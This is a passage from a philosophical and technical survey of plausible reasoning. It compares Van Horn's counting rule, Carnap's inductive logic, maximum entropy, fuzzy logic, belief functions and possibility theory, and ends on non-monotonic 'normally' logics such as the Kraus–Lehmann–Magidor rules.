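- If hk is true and a swan is in state j, the swan is white when j is at most k, and otherwise it is not white.

Under hk, k of the K states make a swan white, so a swan is white with probability k/K. We get this probability just by counting cases, and the premise itself contains no probabilities.

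With K = 2 and two swans, there are three hypotheses and two states for each swan, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. Each case settles whether the swans are white:

| Hypothesis | Cases | Swan 1 is white | Both are white |
|---|---|---|---|
| h0: no swan is white | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| h1: the frequency is one half | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| h2: every swan is white | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 5 |

Swan 2 is white in six of the twelve cases, so the probability that it is white starts at 1/2. Once we know that swan 1 is white, six cases remain, and swan 2 is white in five of them, so the probability rises to 5/6. The observation rules out all the cases under h0, half of those under h1 and none under h2.

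With K = 10, there are 1,100 cases. Swan 1 is white in 550 of them and both swans are white in 385, so the probability that swan 2 is white given that swan 1 is white is 385/550 = 0.7. The general formula is (2K+1)/(3K), which approaches 2/3, the value c* gives, as K grows. A large enough K also brings the probability as close to c* as we like for longer runs. After ten white swans, the premise with K = 10 gives the eleventh a probability of about 0.95, while c* gives 0.92.

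Each hypothesis covers the same number of cases, so each has probability 1/(K+1) before we see any swans. The preprint of Van Horn's paper has 1/(k+1), with a lowercase k, which must be a misprint because it would give h0 probability 1.

This premise does not conflict with R2 or R3. The symbol x1 now occurs in the premise, so "x1 if and only if (r or not r)" no longer defines a new symbol, and x1 is no longer irrelevant information.

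### Where unequal probabilities come from

The same method also answers the worry that the theorem allows only equal probabilities. The truth assignments are equally probable, but statements can be true in different numbers of them, so their probabilities can differ. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, we can use ten hidden states and a premise that makes "heads" true in exactly seven of them. Any other fraction works the same way. Van Horn notes that Bertrand's boxes are already an example.

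But this flexibility also makes the theorem less informative than it seems. The counting rule fixes the probabilities once we have the premise, but we can get almost any probabilities we like by choosing a suitable premise. We still make the choice that λ represents in Carnap's system, but now we make it when we write the premise.

The difference is large for universal laws. Under c*, the probability that the first n swans are all white is 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1). With infinitely many swans, the law "all swans are white" therefore has probability 0, and it stays at 0 however many white swans we see. Even in a population of 1,000, the law has a probability of only 11/1001, or about 1 percent, after ten white swans.

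Carnap did not think this mattered much in practice. An engineer who calls a law of mechanics reliable is betting that this bridge will not be an exception, not that the law has no exceptions anywhere in space and time. On this view, a law's reliability is the probability that it holds in the next case, which can come close to 1 under c*.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys wanted laws themselves to gain support. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) explains that Jeffreys gave the law an initial probability of one half and spread the other half evenly over all the other frequencies. After n white swans out of n, the law then has probability (n+1)/(n+2), which is 11/12 for ten swans. The probability that the eleventh swan is white rises to 143/144. In Van Horn's construction, we can get the same effect by splitting hK into K smaller cases, so that it has the same probability as the other K hypotheses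 together.

The choice of K also affects more than precision. With K = 10, the hypothesis that all swans are white starts at 1/11 and reaches about 2/3 after ten white swans. If we make K larger to get closer to c*, the hypothesis starts lower, and its probability after the same ten swans approaches 0 as K grows. So two people who both say they know nothing about the frequency can reach very different conclusions about the law, depending on how finely they divide the possibilities.

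Costa calls Jeffreys's choice arbitrary, because no data can tell us how much probability a law should start with. He nevertheless follows Jaynes in thinking that the problem of induction dissolves once we ask only for beliefs that are coherent with our information. On this view, we don't have to prove that the future will resemble the past. This seems right, but it does less than Carnap hoped for. All the premises above are coherent, so coherence doesn't help someone choose among them.

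It is also unclear what the hidden symbols mean. Saying that each swan is in one of ten states is much less natural than saying that swans have some unknown frequency of being white, and Van Horn himself only asks us to "imagine" the states. They are there to produce the right fractions. If so, we must already have had the probabilities in mind when we wrote the formulas, and the formulas record a judgment we made in some other way. Van Horn can fairly reply that this is no objection to the theorem, which is about what follows from a premise, not where premises come from. But finding the premises is the most difficult part of the work, and it remains outside the logic.

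### Premises that contain probabilities

Van Horn leaves open the possibility that some background knowledge cannot be written as formulas. If so, the obvious alternative is to allow premises that mention probabilities. The doctor who senses a connection between two symptoms could then say that the second has probability 0.8 given the first, without inventing hidden states.

*The Principles of Probability* takes this route. Each of its basic statements consists of a set of premises, a formula and a number, and nine rules of inference let us derive new statements from given ones. For example, if the addition rule gives "A or not A" the probability 2, the statements it was applied to are inconsistent. The counting rule requires a formula with probability 1 to follow from its premises, but the first seven rules leave this open.

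Rules of this kind usually leave many probabilities undetermined. If we know only that A has probability 0.6 and B has probability 0.7, the probability of "A and B" can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská asked how a sensible reasoner should choose one probability function from all those that fit, assuming that the given statements are everything the reasoner knows. Paris and Vencovská (1990), in *A note on the inevitability of maximum entropy*, set out requirements for such a choice, among them:

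- Equivalence. Two sets of statements that the same probability functions satisfy lead to the same choice.
- Renaming. The names of the possible cases make no difference.
- Irrelevance. Adding information about a separate subject, in a separate vocabulary, changes nothing in the original one.
- Independence. If all we know about B and C is how probable each is given A, then we treat them as independent given A.

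The remaining requirements include that small changes in the given probabilities should not cause jumps in the result, and that learning something we had already concluded should change nothing. Only the method of maximum entropy satisfies all the requirements. Paris later recalled that this greatly surprised him and Vencovská.

The entropy of a probability distribution is the sum of −p log p over all the cases, where p is the probability of each case. It is highest when the probability is spread evenly. The method chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know. In the three-ticket lottery, suppose a reliable tip gives ticket 1 a probability of one half. Splitting the other half evenly between tickets 2 and 3 gives an entropy of 1.5 (using logarithms to base 2), while splitting it into 1/3 and 1/6 gives about 1.46, so the method gives tickets 2 and 3 a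 quarter each. It treats the statements A and B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, as independent and gives "A and B" a probability of 0.42.

Equivalence and irrelevance closely resemble R1 and R3, and renaming corresponds to a result Van Horn derived from R1 and R2. If no probabilities are given, the entropy is highest when all cases are equally probable, so the method agrees with the counting rule. The method is more general than the counting rule because it can also use the tip about ticket 1, but it starts from stronger assumptions. Paris and Vencovská assume that degrees of belief are probabilities, while Van Horn proves it.

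However, maximum entropy doesn't resolve Carnap's objection. Suppose we know only that each swan is white with probability 0.9. The method makes the swans independent, so after we observe ten white swans, the probability that the eleventh is white is still 0.9. To learn from the ten swans, we again need a premise that connects the swans.

There is some disagreement about how much maximum entropy depends on arbitrary choices. *What You See Is What You Get* (2014) rejects the common views that the method's results depend on the choice of language, that it claims to produce objective facts, and that it includes the principle of insufficient reason and so inherits its paradoxes. According to *The Irrelevant Information Principle for Collective Probabilistic Reasoning*, very few methods satisfy the irrelevance requirement even for a single reasoner. *A Foundational Approach to Generalising the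 Maximum Entropy Inference Process* (2015) extends maximum entropy to several people whose beliefs may contradict one another. Maximum entropy satisfies the irrelevance requirement for a single reasoner, but its natural version for groups does not satisfy the most direct extension of that requirement.

### Attractive principles that conflict

Carnap's program continues as pure inductive logic. It studies which probability functions a rational agent could adopt before learning anything about a world of individuals and properties. Like Van Horn, its researchers propose principles and see which functions satisfy them. But their list of plausible principles is much longer than his, and no function satisfies all of them.

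The most widely accepted principle is that it makes no difference which individuals are involved. *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic* (2013) notes that both founders of the subject, W. E. Johnson and Carnap, accepted it. Irrelevance is more contentious. If statements about different individuals have to be independent, seeing ten white swans cannot change the probability that the eleventh is white, just as on Wittgenstein's account. A weaker principle requires independence only for statements that share no individuals or properties. This lets us learn from the ten swans, because the statements about all eleven mention the property of being white.

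Van Horn's R3 is worded like the weaker principle but has the effect of the stronger one, because x1 and x11 share no symbol. Adding a fifth requirement, that observing white swans should raise the probability that further swans are white even without a premise connecting them, would contradict R1 and R2.

Another principle in the 2013 paper is that a rational function should extend to larger languages, and that the extended functions should satisfy the same principles. Using c* in every language violates this. If whiteness is the only property in the language, then after ten white swans c* gives a probability of 11/12 that the eleventh is white. Adding a word for "large" changes the probability to 12/14, although we have learned nothing about size. Carnap's later functions avoid the problem if we keep λ the same in every language.

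Johnson proposed that the probability that the next individual has a certain combination of properties should depend only on how many individuals we have seen and how many of them had that combination. If there are at least two properties, this principle and the equal treatment of individuals lead to Carnap's family, including its two extremes. These requirements conflict with another attractive one, that every satisfiable sentence, including a universal law, have a positive probability. A law about infinitely many individuals has probability 0 for every positive λ and under the counting rule. Only the extreme with λ = 0 gives such laws a positive probability, and it does so by ruling out in advance that any two individuals differ.

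## Degrees that are not probabilities

Carnap's functions, the counting rule and the method of maximum entropy all produce probabilities. Many-valued logic, belief functions and possibility theory also assign statements degrees between certainly false and certainly true, but these degrees break the laws of probability. Many-valued logic breaks the laws to keep values truth-functional. The other two break them so that a statement stays undecided when the premise neither proves nor disproves it, however many cases the statement covers. Entailment also leaves such statements undecided, but the counting rule does not.

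### Truth-functional degrees in the lottery

Many-valued logics are truth-functional, like classical logic, but allow more than two truth values, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* explains. In fuzzy logic, which goes back to a 1965 paper by Lotfi Zadeh, the truth values are degrees from 0 to 1. The degree of "not A" is one minus the degree of A, "A and B" has the lesser of the degrees of A and B, and "A or B" has the greater.

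If these degrees stand for credibility, the objection about "heads and heads" and "heads and not heads" also applies to the three-ticket lottery. Since s1 and s2 are interchangeable, they should have the same degree. A truth-functional rule must then give "s1 and s1", which may be true, the same degree as "s1 and s2", which is impossible. This rules out every truth-functional rule for "and", including the fuzzy one. The argument assumes less than the earlier one about "or", which used R4, because it requires only that an impossible statement rank below one that may be true.

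Giving s1 and s2 different degrees does not solve the problem. In his 2003 paper, Van Horn worked out what follows if the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the separate plausibilities of A and B, and that of "not A" only on that of A. Say that rain in Lima has degree 0.7 and no rain has degree 0.3. Rain and no rain together are impossible, so the rule for "and" has to turn 0.7 and 0.3 into "certainly false". If "ticket 1 wins" also has degree 0.3, the same rule makes "it rains in Lima and ticket 1 wins" certainly false, although the two events are unrelated.

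The computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proved that if a finite collection of statements obeys all the classical equivalences, and continuous truth-functional rules determine the degrees, then every degree is 0 or 1. For the lottery, this leaves three assignments, each giving one ticket degree 1 and the other two degree 0. Under a truth-functional measure of credibility, one ticket would therefore have to be certain to win before the draw.

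### Elkan's theorem and the reply

In *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1994), Elkan reached a similar conclusion from a single equivalence. In classical logic, "not both A and not-B" and "B, or neither A nor B" both mean "if A then B". If A has degree 0.2 and B has degree 0.4, the fuzzy rules give the first version 0.8 and the second 0.6. Elkan proved that the two versions always agree only if any two statements have either the same degree or degrees that add to 1. So if one statement has degree 0, every other statement must have degree 0 or 1.

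Dubois, Prade and Philippe Smets replied in the same issue as Elkan, pointing out that nobody working seriously on fuzzy sets had assumed that all classical equivalences hold. The fuzzy rules preserve some of them, such as the equivalence of "A and A" with A, but not the law that "B or not B" is certainly true. Elkan's equivalence depends on this law, because the second version expands to "(not A or B) and (B or not B)". The law is doubtful for borderline cases of a vague word like "tall".

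This defense of fuzzy logic works only if the degrees measure truth and not credibility. In Van Horn's terms, fuzzy logic gives up R1. Two other contributors to the symposium, Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel, described what happens if the degrees measure credibility. A plane has crashed in a remote place, and nobody knows whether a passenger, John Doe, survived. If "he is alive" has degree 0.5, so do "he is dead" and "he is both dead and alive". Dubois and Prade don't dispute this. In *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?* (1994), they argue that degrees of uncertainty about ordinary true-or-false statements cannot be truth-functional for all the connectives. They also tried a system that is almost truth-functional and found that it could express too little.

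One of Elkan's examples is less successful. A watermelon is defined as a melon that is red inside and green outside, and the evidence for these two properties has strength 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The fuzzy rule gives "it is a watermelon" 0.5, but Elkan wanted more because the two signs reinforce each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets answered that probability would not give more than 0.5 either. They are right, because a statement that requires two things cannot be more credible than either one. Elkan is still right that no fixed rule for "and" can be correct in every case, since the probabilities of two statements do not determine the probability of both.

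The collapse argument against fuzzy logic fails, but this does not show that fuzzy logic is a good model of anything. Serchuk rejects the paradox in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic* but holds that supporters of fuzzy logic still have to explain why we should use it for vagueness or uncertainty.

### Belief functions

Belief functions are not truth-functional, and they allow two numbers per statement. The statistician Arthur Dempster developed the underlying mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory in his 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. Shafer's *Constructive Probability* describes the central idea as splitting the evidence into independent parts, judging each separately, and combining the judgments by formal rules.

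Probability distributes a total weight of 1 over the individual outcomes. A belief function distributes it over *sets* of outcomes. The weight on a set is its mass, and it represents evidence that the true outcome is somewhere in the set, without any indication of where. Two numbers follow for each statement A:

- The belief in A is the total mass of the sets in which every outcome makes A true.
- The plausibility of A is the total mass of the sets in which at least one outcome makes A true. (This is narrower than Van Horn's use of the word.)

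Belief measures how far the evidence supports A, and plausibility measures how far the evidence fails to count against A. The plausibility of A is one minus the belief in "not A".

In the three-ticket lottery, we know only that one of the tickets wins, so the whole mass of 1 goes on the set of all three. The statement s1 therefore has belief 0 and plausibility 1, as does every other undecided statement, such as "s1 or s2". Certain statements have 1 for both, and impossible ones have 0 for both. Without further evidence, the pair of numbers is another way of writing the three-valued function, which satisfies R1 to R3 but breaks R4.

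The pairs become more informative when there is evidence. Suppose a witness to the draw tells us that ticket 3 lost, and there is a 60 percent chance that the witness is reliable. If the witness is not reliable, the report tells us nothing either way. So 0.6 of the mass goes on the set of tickets 1 and 2, and 0.4 stays on the set of all three:

| Statement | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 1 |
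| s2 | 0 | 1 |
| s3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| s1 or s2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| s1 or s3 | 0 | 1 |
| s2 or s3 | 0 | 1 |

The belief in "s1 or s2" is 0.6, although the beliefs in s1 and s2 are both 0. A probability function would have to divide the 0.6 between the two tickets, but the witness gave us no reason to prefer any particular division. R4 still fails, because s1 and "s1 or s3" have the same pair of values even though ticket 3 might have won.

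### Combining evidence

Dempster's rule combines independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their masses and keeping only the outcomes the sets share. If a second witness, with a 50 percent chance of being reliable, tells us that ticket 2 lost, then both witnesses are reliable with probability 0.3, in which case only ticket 1 can have won. The belief in s1 rises from 0 to 0.3. When some combinations share no outcome, the rule discards their mass and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

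This rule has drawn more criticism than any other part of the theory. Pearl concluded in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* that belief functions have basic difficulties with representing incomplete knowledge, updating beliefs and pooling evidence.

Bertrand's boxes illustrate the difficulty with updating. We choose one of the three boxes with equal chances, and someone opens one of its drawers, but we have no idea how that person decides which drawer to open. There are four outcomes, each consisting of a box and the coin we see:

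1. The all-gold box, with a gold coin showing, has mass 1/3.
2. The all-silver box, with a silver coin showing, has mass 1/3.
3. The mixed box has mass 1/3, which belongs to the set of its two outcomes, gold showing and silver showing.

Seeing gold rules out the all-silver box, and the remaining masses rescale to 1/2 each. Our belief that we have the mixed box therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Seeing silver would have the same effect, so the belief rises whichever coin appears. Bertrand thought this result made no sense.

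The problem disappears if we know that the person opens a drawer at random, because the mass of the mixed box then splits into 1/6 and 1/6, and the rule gives 1/3. Without that knowledge, let q be the chance that the person shows us the gold coin if the box is mixed. After we see gold, the probability of the mixed box is q/(1 + q), which is 1/2 only if q is 1. After we see silver, it is 1/2 only if q is 0, so no single value of q justifies both answers. Shafer need not accept this comparison, since he does not regard belief and plausibility as bounds on an unknown probability. *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions* describes the interval from 0 to 1 as the proper representation of ignorance, calls it regrettable that he rejects the reading as bounds, and criticizes the combination rule on other grounds. But if the numbers are not bounds on a probability, it is harder to justify a belief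 of 1/2 after seeing either coin.

### Shafer's case against a single number

Shafer objects to three of Cox's requirements: C1 (plausibilities are real numbers), C3 (the plausibility of A fixes that of "not A") and C5 (the rule for "and"). He argues, in a passage Van Horn quotes, that a single number is not enough because a degree of belief in A does not tell us how far we doubt A. For example, someone may have no reason to believe there is life around the star Sirius and no reason to believe there isn't. A low degree of belief in A can come from strong evidence against A or from a lack of any evidence, and a single number cannot distinguish the two cases.

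Shafer's main example is also about Sirius, and whether there is life around it. If we give equal probabilities to "there is life" and "there is no life", life has probability 1/2. If we instead give equal probabilities to "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", life has probability 1/3, although our evidence is the same. A belief function can put all its mass on the full set of possibilities, which gives life belief 0 and plausibility 1 in both cases.

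Van Horn replies, with an argument he thinks comes from Jaynes, that the two lists express different information. The second leaves out "life but no planets", so it assumes that life needs planets. The counting rule is consistent with his reply. If l stands for "there is life" and p for "there are planets", l is true in two of the four cases when there is no premise, and in one of three when the premise is "if l then p".

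This removes the inconsistency, but not the whole difficulty. If life also needs liquid water, which may or may not be present, the probability falls to 1/5. With ten necessary conditions that are otherwise unrelated, it falls to 1/1,025. Someone could know that life needs all ten without having any evidence about whether Sirius meets them. Van Horn can say that a hypothesis requiring ten uncertain things deserves little credence, and that we should also list the conditions that would make life likely. For Shafer, the number comes entirely from listing connections between statements, and reporting it as if we had learned something about Sirius is misleading.

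### The rule for "not"

The dispute about C3 continued on a mailing list, where *About Cox approach* objected that Jaynes argues at length for the rule about "and" but says almost nothing in defense of the rule about "not". It accepted that the plausibilities of A and "not A" must be related somehow, but suggested that a weaker relation might do, such as that they add to at most 1. Van Horn answered that exactly one of A and "not A" is true, so evidence for one is evidence against the other, and that only someone who thought both might be true could believe A more without believing "not A" less.

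Another message, *Re: About Cox approach*, illustrated the opposing view with a patient who has a cough. Before the cough, the belief that the patient does not have lung cancer is 0.95, the belief that the patient does is tiny, and the rest is uncommitted. The cough moves a little of the uncommitted belief to lung cancer, raising the belief in lung cancer to 0.00001 and leaving the belief in "not lung cancer" at 0.95.

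But the *plausibility* of "not lung cancer" falls in this example, from 0.999999 to 0.99999, so Van Horn's principle holds for the pair of numbers, though not for the belief alone. Belief functions have a fixed rule for "not" that applies to pairs: if A has belief b and plausibility p, "not A" has belief 1 − p and plausibility 1 − b. The real disagreement is about C1, and Van Horn came close to saying so when he wrote that the two sides were using "degree of belief" for entirely different concepts.

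### Possibility theory

Possibility theory also uses two numbers, but it starts from a ranking of the outcomes. Each outcome has a possibility from 0 (excluded) to 1 (entirely unsurprising), and at least one outcome has possibility 1. The possibility of a statement is the highest possibility of any outcome that makes it true. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) explains that possibility theory uses optimization where probability theory uses integration. The necessity of a statement A is one minus the possibility of "not A", and measures how certain A is.

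Fuzzy sets are one source of such rankings. Dubois, Prade and Smets suggest that when we know only that John is tall, we can take the degree to which a given height counts as tall as the possibility that John has that height. The statement "John is over 185 centimeters" is still either true or false, and the degrees represent only what we know about it.

With no evidence about the lottery, every ticket has possibility 1. Both s1 and "s1 or s2" then have possibility 1 and necessity 0, so they tie, as they do with belief functions. Now suppose the evidence points towards ticket 1, and the possibilities of the three tickets are 1, 0.7 and 0.2:

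| Statement | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| s2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| s3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| s1 or s2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| s1 or s3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| s2 or s3 | 0.7 | 0 |

Here s1 ties with "s1 or s3", and s2 ties with "s2 or s3", on both numbers. More evidence of this kind cannot remove all the ties. Whenever at least three outcomes are open, one has possibility 1, and the more possible of any two others ties with the statement that one or the other of those two is true. The two tied statements have the same possibility, and both have necessity 0 because they leave out an outcome with possibility 1. Belief functions can avoid ties by putting mass on individual outcomes, in which case they become ordinary probabilities, but possibility theory can satisfy R4 only in the smallest problems.

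As *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) notes, possibility measures are the belief functions whose masses lie on nested sets. The table comes from putting mass 0.3 on ticket 1, 0.5 on the set of tickets 1 and 2, and 0.2 on the set of all three. Belief then equals necessity, and plausibility equals possibility.

Dubois, Prade and Smets point out that each measure is truth-functional for one connective. The probability of A determines that of "not A", the possibilities of A and B determine that of "A or B", and the necessity of "A and B" is the lesser of the necessities of A and B. The conjunction of any number of statements with necessity 0.8 therefore also has necessity 0.8, whereas with probabilities the uncertainties could add up. Each measure avoids the collapse because it is truth-functional for only one connective. For example, before we know anything, s1 and "not s1" both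 have possibility 1, but "s1 and not s1" has possibility 0.

### Possibility theory from Cox-style axioms

If C5 did not require the rule for "and" to be strictly increasing, it would allow the lesser of two values in place of their product. Jah (2026), in *The Geometry of Knowing*, tries to derive possibility theory in this way. The axioms are that a statement is at most as plausible as anything it implies, and that the plausibility of "A and B" is a function F of the plausibility of A given B and that of B. In addition, the plausibility of A determines that of "not A", and certain truth and falsity have the values 1 and 0. According to Jah, taking F to be the lesser of its two arguments gives the maximum rule for "or", while taking F to be their product and adding the values of mutually exclusive statements gives probability.

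The derivation rewrites "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)" and applies the rules for "not" and "and". The rule for "and" requires the plausibility of "not A" *given* "not B", but the derivation uses the plausibility of "not A" on its own. This makes the system truth-functional. If A has the value a, "not A" has 1 − a, and the maximum rule gives "A or not A" the greater of the two. Since "A or not A" is certainly true, the greater value must be 1, so a has to be 0 or 1.

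The three-valued function is also a direct counterexample. When undecided statements have the value 1/2, it satisfies all four of Jah's axioms and takes the lesser value for "and", but it breaks the maximum rule because s1 and "s2 or s3" both have the value 1/2, while "s1 or s2 or s3" has the value 1. According to Halpern's *Technical Addendum*, Dubois and Prade had already used a finite example that also takes the lesser value for "and" against Cox.

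Possibility theory cannot satisfy Jah's axioms either, because they include a fixed rule for "not". In the table above, s1 and "s1 or s2" both have possibility 1, but their negations have possibilities 0.7 and 0.2. An axiomatic derivation of possibility theory therefore has to drop C3 for single numbers, and replacing the product with the minimum does not do that.

*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) takes possibilities as given and derives only how they should change with evidence. Its axioms include that the order in which evidence arrives should make no difference, and that evidence which does not distinguish between outcomes should change nothing. If there are at least three outcomes, the axioms lead to a single form of update. We multiply the possibility of each outcome by a factor that is smaller the worse the outcome fits the evidence, then rescale so that the highest possibility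 is 1. If the factors for our three tickets are 0.5, 1 and 1, the possibilities 1, 0.7 and 0.2 become about 0.71, 1 and 0.29. The axioms do not determine how strongly the evidence should count, so the update contains a free constant.

### Does an extra possibility make a statement more credible?

Belief functions and possibility theory both satisfy a weak form of R4. If A implies B, then B never has a lower belief, plausibility, possibility or necessity than A. They violate only the requirement that B be strictly more credible than A whenever B also holds in an open case where A does not.

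Large lotteries make the best case for that demand. With a thousand tickets and no evidence except that exactly one wins, "ticket 1 wins" and "one of tickets 1 to 999 wins" both have belief 0 and plausibility 1, yet hardly anyone would regard them as equally credible. A supporter of belief functions can answer that we are thinking of real lotteries, in which we know that the draw is fair. This knowledge is evidence that puts a mass of 1/1000 on each ticket, so belief and plausibility both equal the ordinary probability. That exactly one ticket wins does not imply that the draw is fair. If the thousand statements were unfamiliar explanations of an event, and we knew only that exactly one was correct, it would be less obvious that 999 of them together deserve 999 times the credence of the other.

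Giving every ticket belief 0 and plausibility 1 treats the tickets just as equally as the counting rule does by giving each a probability of 1/3. Only R4 turns this equal treatment into numbers.

Both sides also claim to extend classical logic. Van Horn finds an ordering of plausibility in the implication relation. In *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics*, Dubois and Prade treat the propositional calculus as an all-or-nothing version of possibility theory. Outcomes that the premise allows have possibility 1, the rest have possibility 0, and a statement has necessity 1 exactly when the premise entails it. Their survey *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning* (1994) requires a formalism to separate facts from general knowledge, represent partial ignorance correctly, and allow conclusions to be withdrawn. It faults classical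 logic on the first and third requirements, but not on the second. On this view, replacing "undecided" with 1/3 loses classical logic's representation of partial ignorance.

A related argument is that a probability does not show why we are uncertain. Dubois (2019), in *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories*, distinguishes uncertainty due to the variability of things like coins and dice from uncertainty due to a lack of information. A probability of one half could describe a coin we have thrown ten thousand times or one we have never seen. Probabilists answer that the difference appears when evidence arrives, as it did with the fair coin and the coin from the trick shop. This is a good answer for coins, but it is weaker for a single question like whether there is life around Sirius, where there are no repeated trials to reveal the difference.

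Instead of choosing one probability function, we could keep every one that the evidence allows. If they all give each ticket a positive probability, they all make "s1 or s2" more probable than s1, as R4 requires. But if we report only the range of probabilities for each statement, both ranges run from 0 to 1, and R4 fails. If we report the full list, with one probability for each function, R4 holds, but s1 and s2 have different lists, so renaming them changes their values and R2 fails. Van Horn's theorem implies that any approach of this kind that satisfies all four requirements reduces to the counting rule.

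The disagreement makes more sense if the two sides are measuring different things. Belief measures how much the evidence supports a statement, and a bare list of possibilities supports "s1 or s2" no more than s1. Credibility, in Van Horn's sense, is how plausible we should find a statement given all we know, and it seems odd to find "s1 or s2" no more plausible than s1 alone. R4 is therefore a reasonable requirement for credibility but not for support. Which of the two we need when we have to act is a separate question.

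### What a bet requires

Suppose someone offers us a contract that pays a dollar if ticket 1 wins. Under the counting rule, it is worth about 33 cents. If we use belief functions, we could take the belief as the most we would pay and the plausibility as the least we would sell for. With no evidence, we would then pay nothing and sell only for a full dollar. This protects us from anyone who has rigged the draw, while someone following the counting rule would pay 30 cents for a ticket that the seller knows has lost. Van Horn would say that a suspicion about the seller belongs in the premise.

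A drawback of this caution is that our decisions depend on whether offers arrive together or separately. If the three contracts are offered separately at 30 cents each, we would refuse every one, although together they cost 90 cents and are certain to pay a dollar. We would accept them as a package, because the belief that one of the tickets wins is 1.

Given a free choice between a ticket that pays on s1 and one that pays on "s1 or s2", we can take the second without using any numbers, because it pays whenever the first does. Entailment alone settles this, so a preference for the second ticket does not prove that R4 is right. The choice between s1 and "s2 or s3" is harder because entailment does not rank them. Both statements have belief 0 and plausibility 1, so these values give us no reason to prefer either. If we can choose tickets at random by throwing a die, we have a reason to prefer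 two tickets to one, because two include the winner with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, however the draw was rigged. But this uses the known probabilities of the die, and it does not help us choose between two particular bets that someone else has put together.

Van Horn sees the lack of a simple decision rule as a weakness of theories that use two numbers. With probabilities, we can multiply the value of each result by its probability, add up the products, and choose the action with the highest total. With a pair of numbers, we also have to decide how cautious to be. Shafer accepts that belief functions have no betting interpretation, but argues that they don't need one because their purpose is to build up judgments from evidence.

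Jah defends the second number on practical grounds and recommends using probabilities only when the gap between possibility and necessity is small enough for the risk involved. He compared a probabilistic and a possibilistic method of tracking an orbiting object over two days. Around the end of the first day, the object maneuvered and one ground station's readings became biased. Both methods finished with an error of about one meter. After the probabilistic method recovered, its reported uncertainty no longer showed any sign of the disturbance, while several of the possibilistic measures remained unsettled. This is some evidence that extra numbers can be useful, but the gap did not distinguish good conditions from bad. It stayed near 0.8 throughout the undisturbed run as well, when the tracking was accurate. One of the early warnings Jah reports also began around day 0.8, before the disturbance,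 so the disturbance can hardly have caused it.

Smets proposed using belief functions to weigh evidence and converting them into probabilities only when we have to bet, by dividing the mass of each set equally among its outcomes. In the lottery without evidence, this gives each ticket 1/3, the same as the counting rule. After the first witness's report that ticket 3 lost, tickets 1 and 2 each get 0.3 from the witness and 0.133 from the uncommitted mass, or about 0.43, and ticket 3 gets about 0.13. As long as some mass remains on the full set, every open outcome has a positive probability, so R4 holds for the probabilities we bet with, though not for the beliefs behind them. But the probability of life around Sirius again depends on how we list the outcomes. It is 1/2 on the shorter list and 1/3 on the longer one.

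## Logics without numbers: whether to keep the conjunction rule

The systems described so far give each statement a value or a pair of values, but we often reason without them. If we know that a shop normally opens at nine, we go there at half past nine, and we turn back when we hear that today is a public holiday. Logics for this kind of reasoning start from facts and from statements that hold "normally", "usually" or "probably", and determine which further statements we may accept. According to Billington (2026), in *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, these words are not synonyms but share a core meaning, that something is true more often than not or that the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against it.

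Such reasoning has to be non-monotonic, as Billington illustrates with cephalopods, a group that includes octopuses and squids. Cephalopods usually have no external shell, but nautiluses, which are also cephalopods, do. If all we know about Nancy is that she is a cephalopod, we should conclude that she probably has no external shell. If we then learn that she is a nautilus, we have to withdraw this conclusion, although everything we knew before is still true.

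The logics in this section all give up monotonicity for this reason. They differ over closure under conjunction, the rule that we may join any two acceptable conclusions with "and". This rule led to the contradiction in the lottery. One tradition keeps it and limits which conclusions we can accept, while Billington drops it.

### Six rules for "normally"

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, observed that people had almost always described non-monotonic reasoning by the one property it lacks. They looked for properties it should have. They write A |~ B for "if A, normally B", which means that someone who knows A is willing to jump to the conclusion B. (The premise comes first here, unlike in Van Horn's A | X.) Their rules are:

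- **Reflexivity.** A |~ A.
- **Left logical equivalence.** If A and B are logically equivalent and A |~ C, then B |~ C.
- **Right weakening.** If A |~ B and B entails C, then A |~ C.
- **Cut.** If A |~ B and "A and B" |~ C, then A |~ C.
- **Cautious monotonicity.** If A |~ B and A |~ C, then "A and B" |~ C.
- **Or.** If A |~ C and B |~ C, then "A or B" |~ C.

Left logical equivalence is the part of Van Horn's R1 that concerns premises, and right weakening is a weak form of his R4. Cut and cautious monotonicity together mean that learning something we already expected should change none of our other expectations. Kraus and colleagues illustrate them with a racehorse called Fireball. If we expect rain tonight, and expect Fireball to win tomorrow if it rains tonight, cut lets us expect Fireball to win. If we expect both rain tonight and a win for Fireball tomorrow, then by cautious monotonicity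 we should still expect Fireball to win once it has started raining.

The list has no separate rule for "and" because it follows from the others. If A |~ B and A |~ C, we can derive A |~ "B and C" in four steps:

1. By cautious monotonicity, "A and B" |~ C.
2. "A and B and C" entails "B and C", so "A and B and C" |~ "B and C" by reflexivity and right weakening.
3. Cut combines these two results into "A and B" |~ "B and C".
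4. Cut combines this with A |~ B to give A |~ "B and C".

Anyone who rejects "and" must therefore also reject cut, cautious monotonicity or one of the simpler rules. Kraus and colleagues concede that cut is open to doubt, because it makes a conclusion as secure as its assumptions, however long the chain of reasoning. They accept it because many interesting systems satisfy it.

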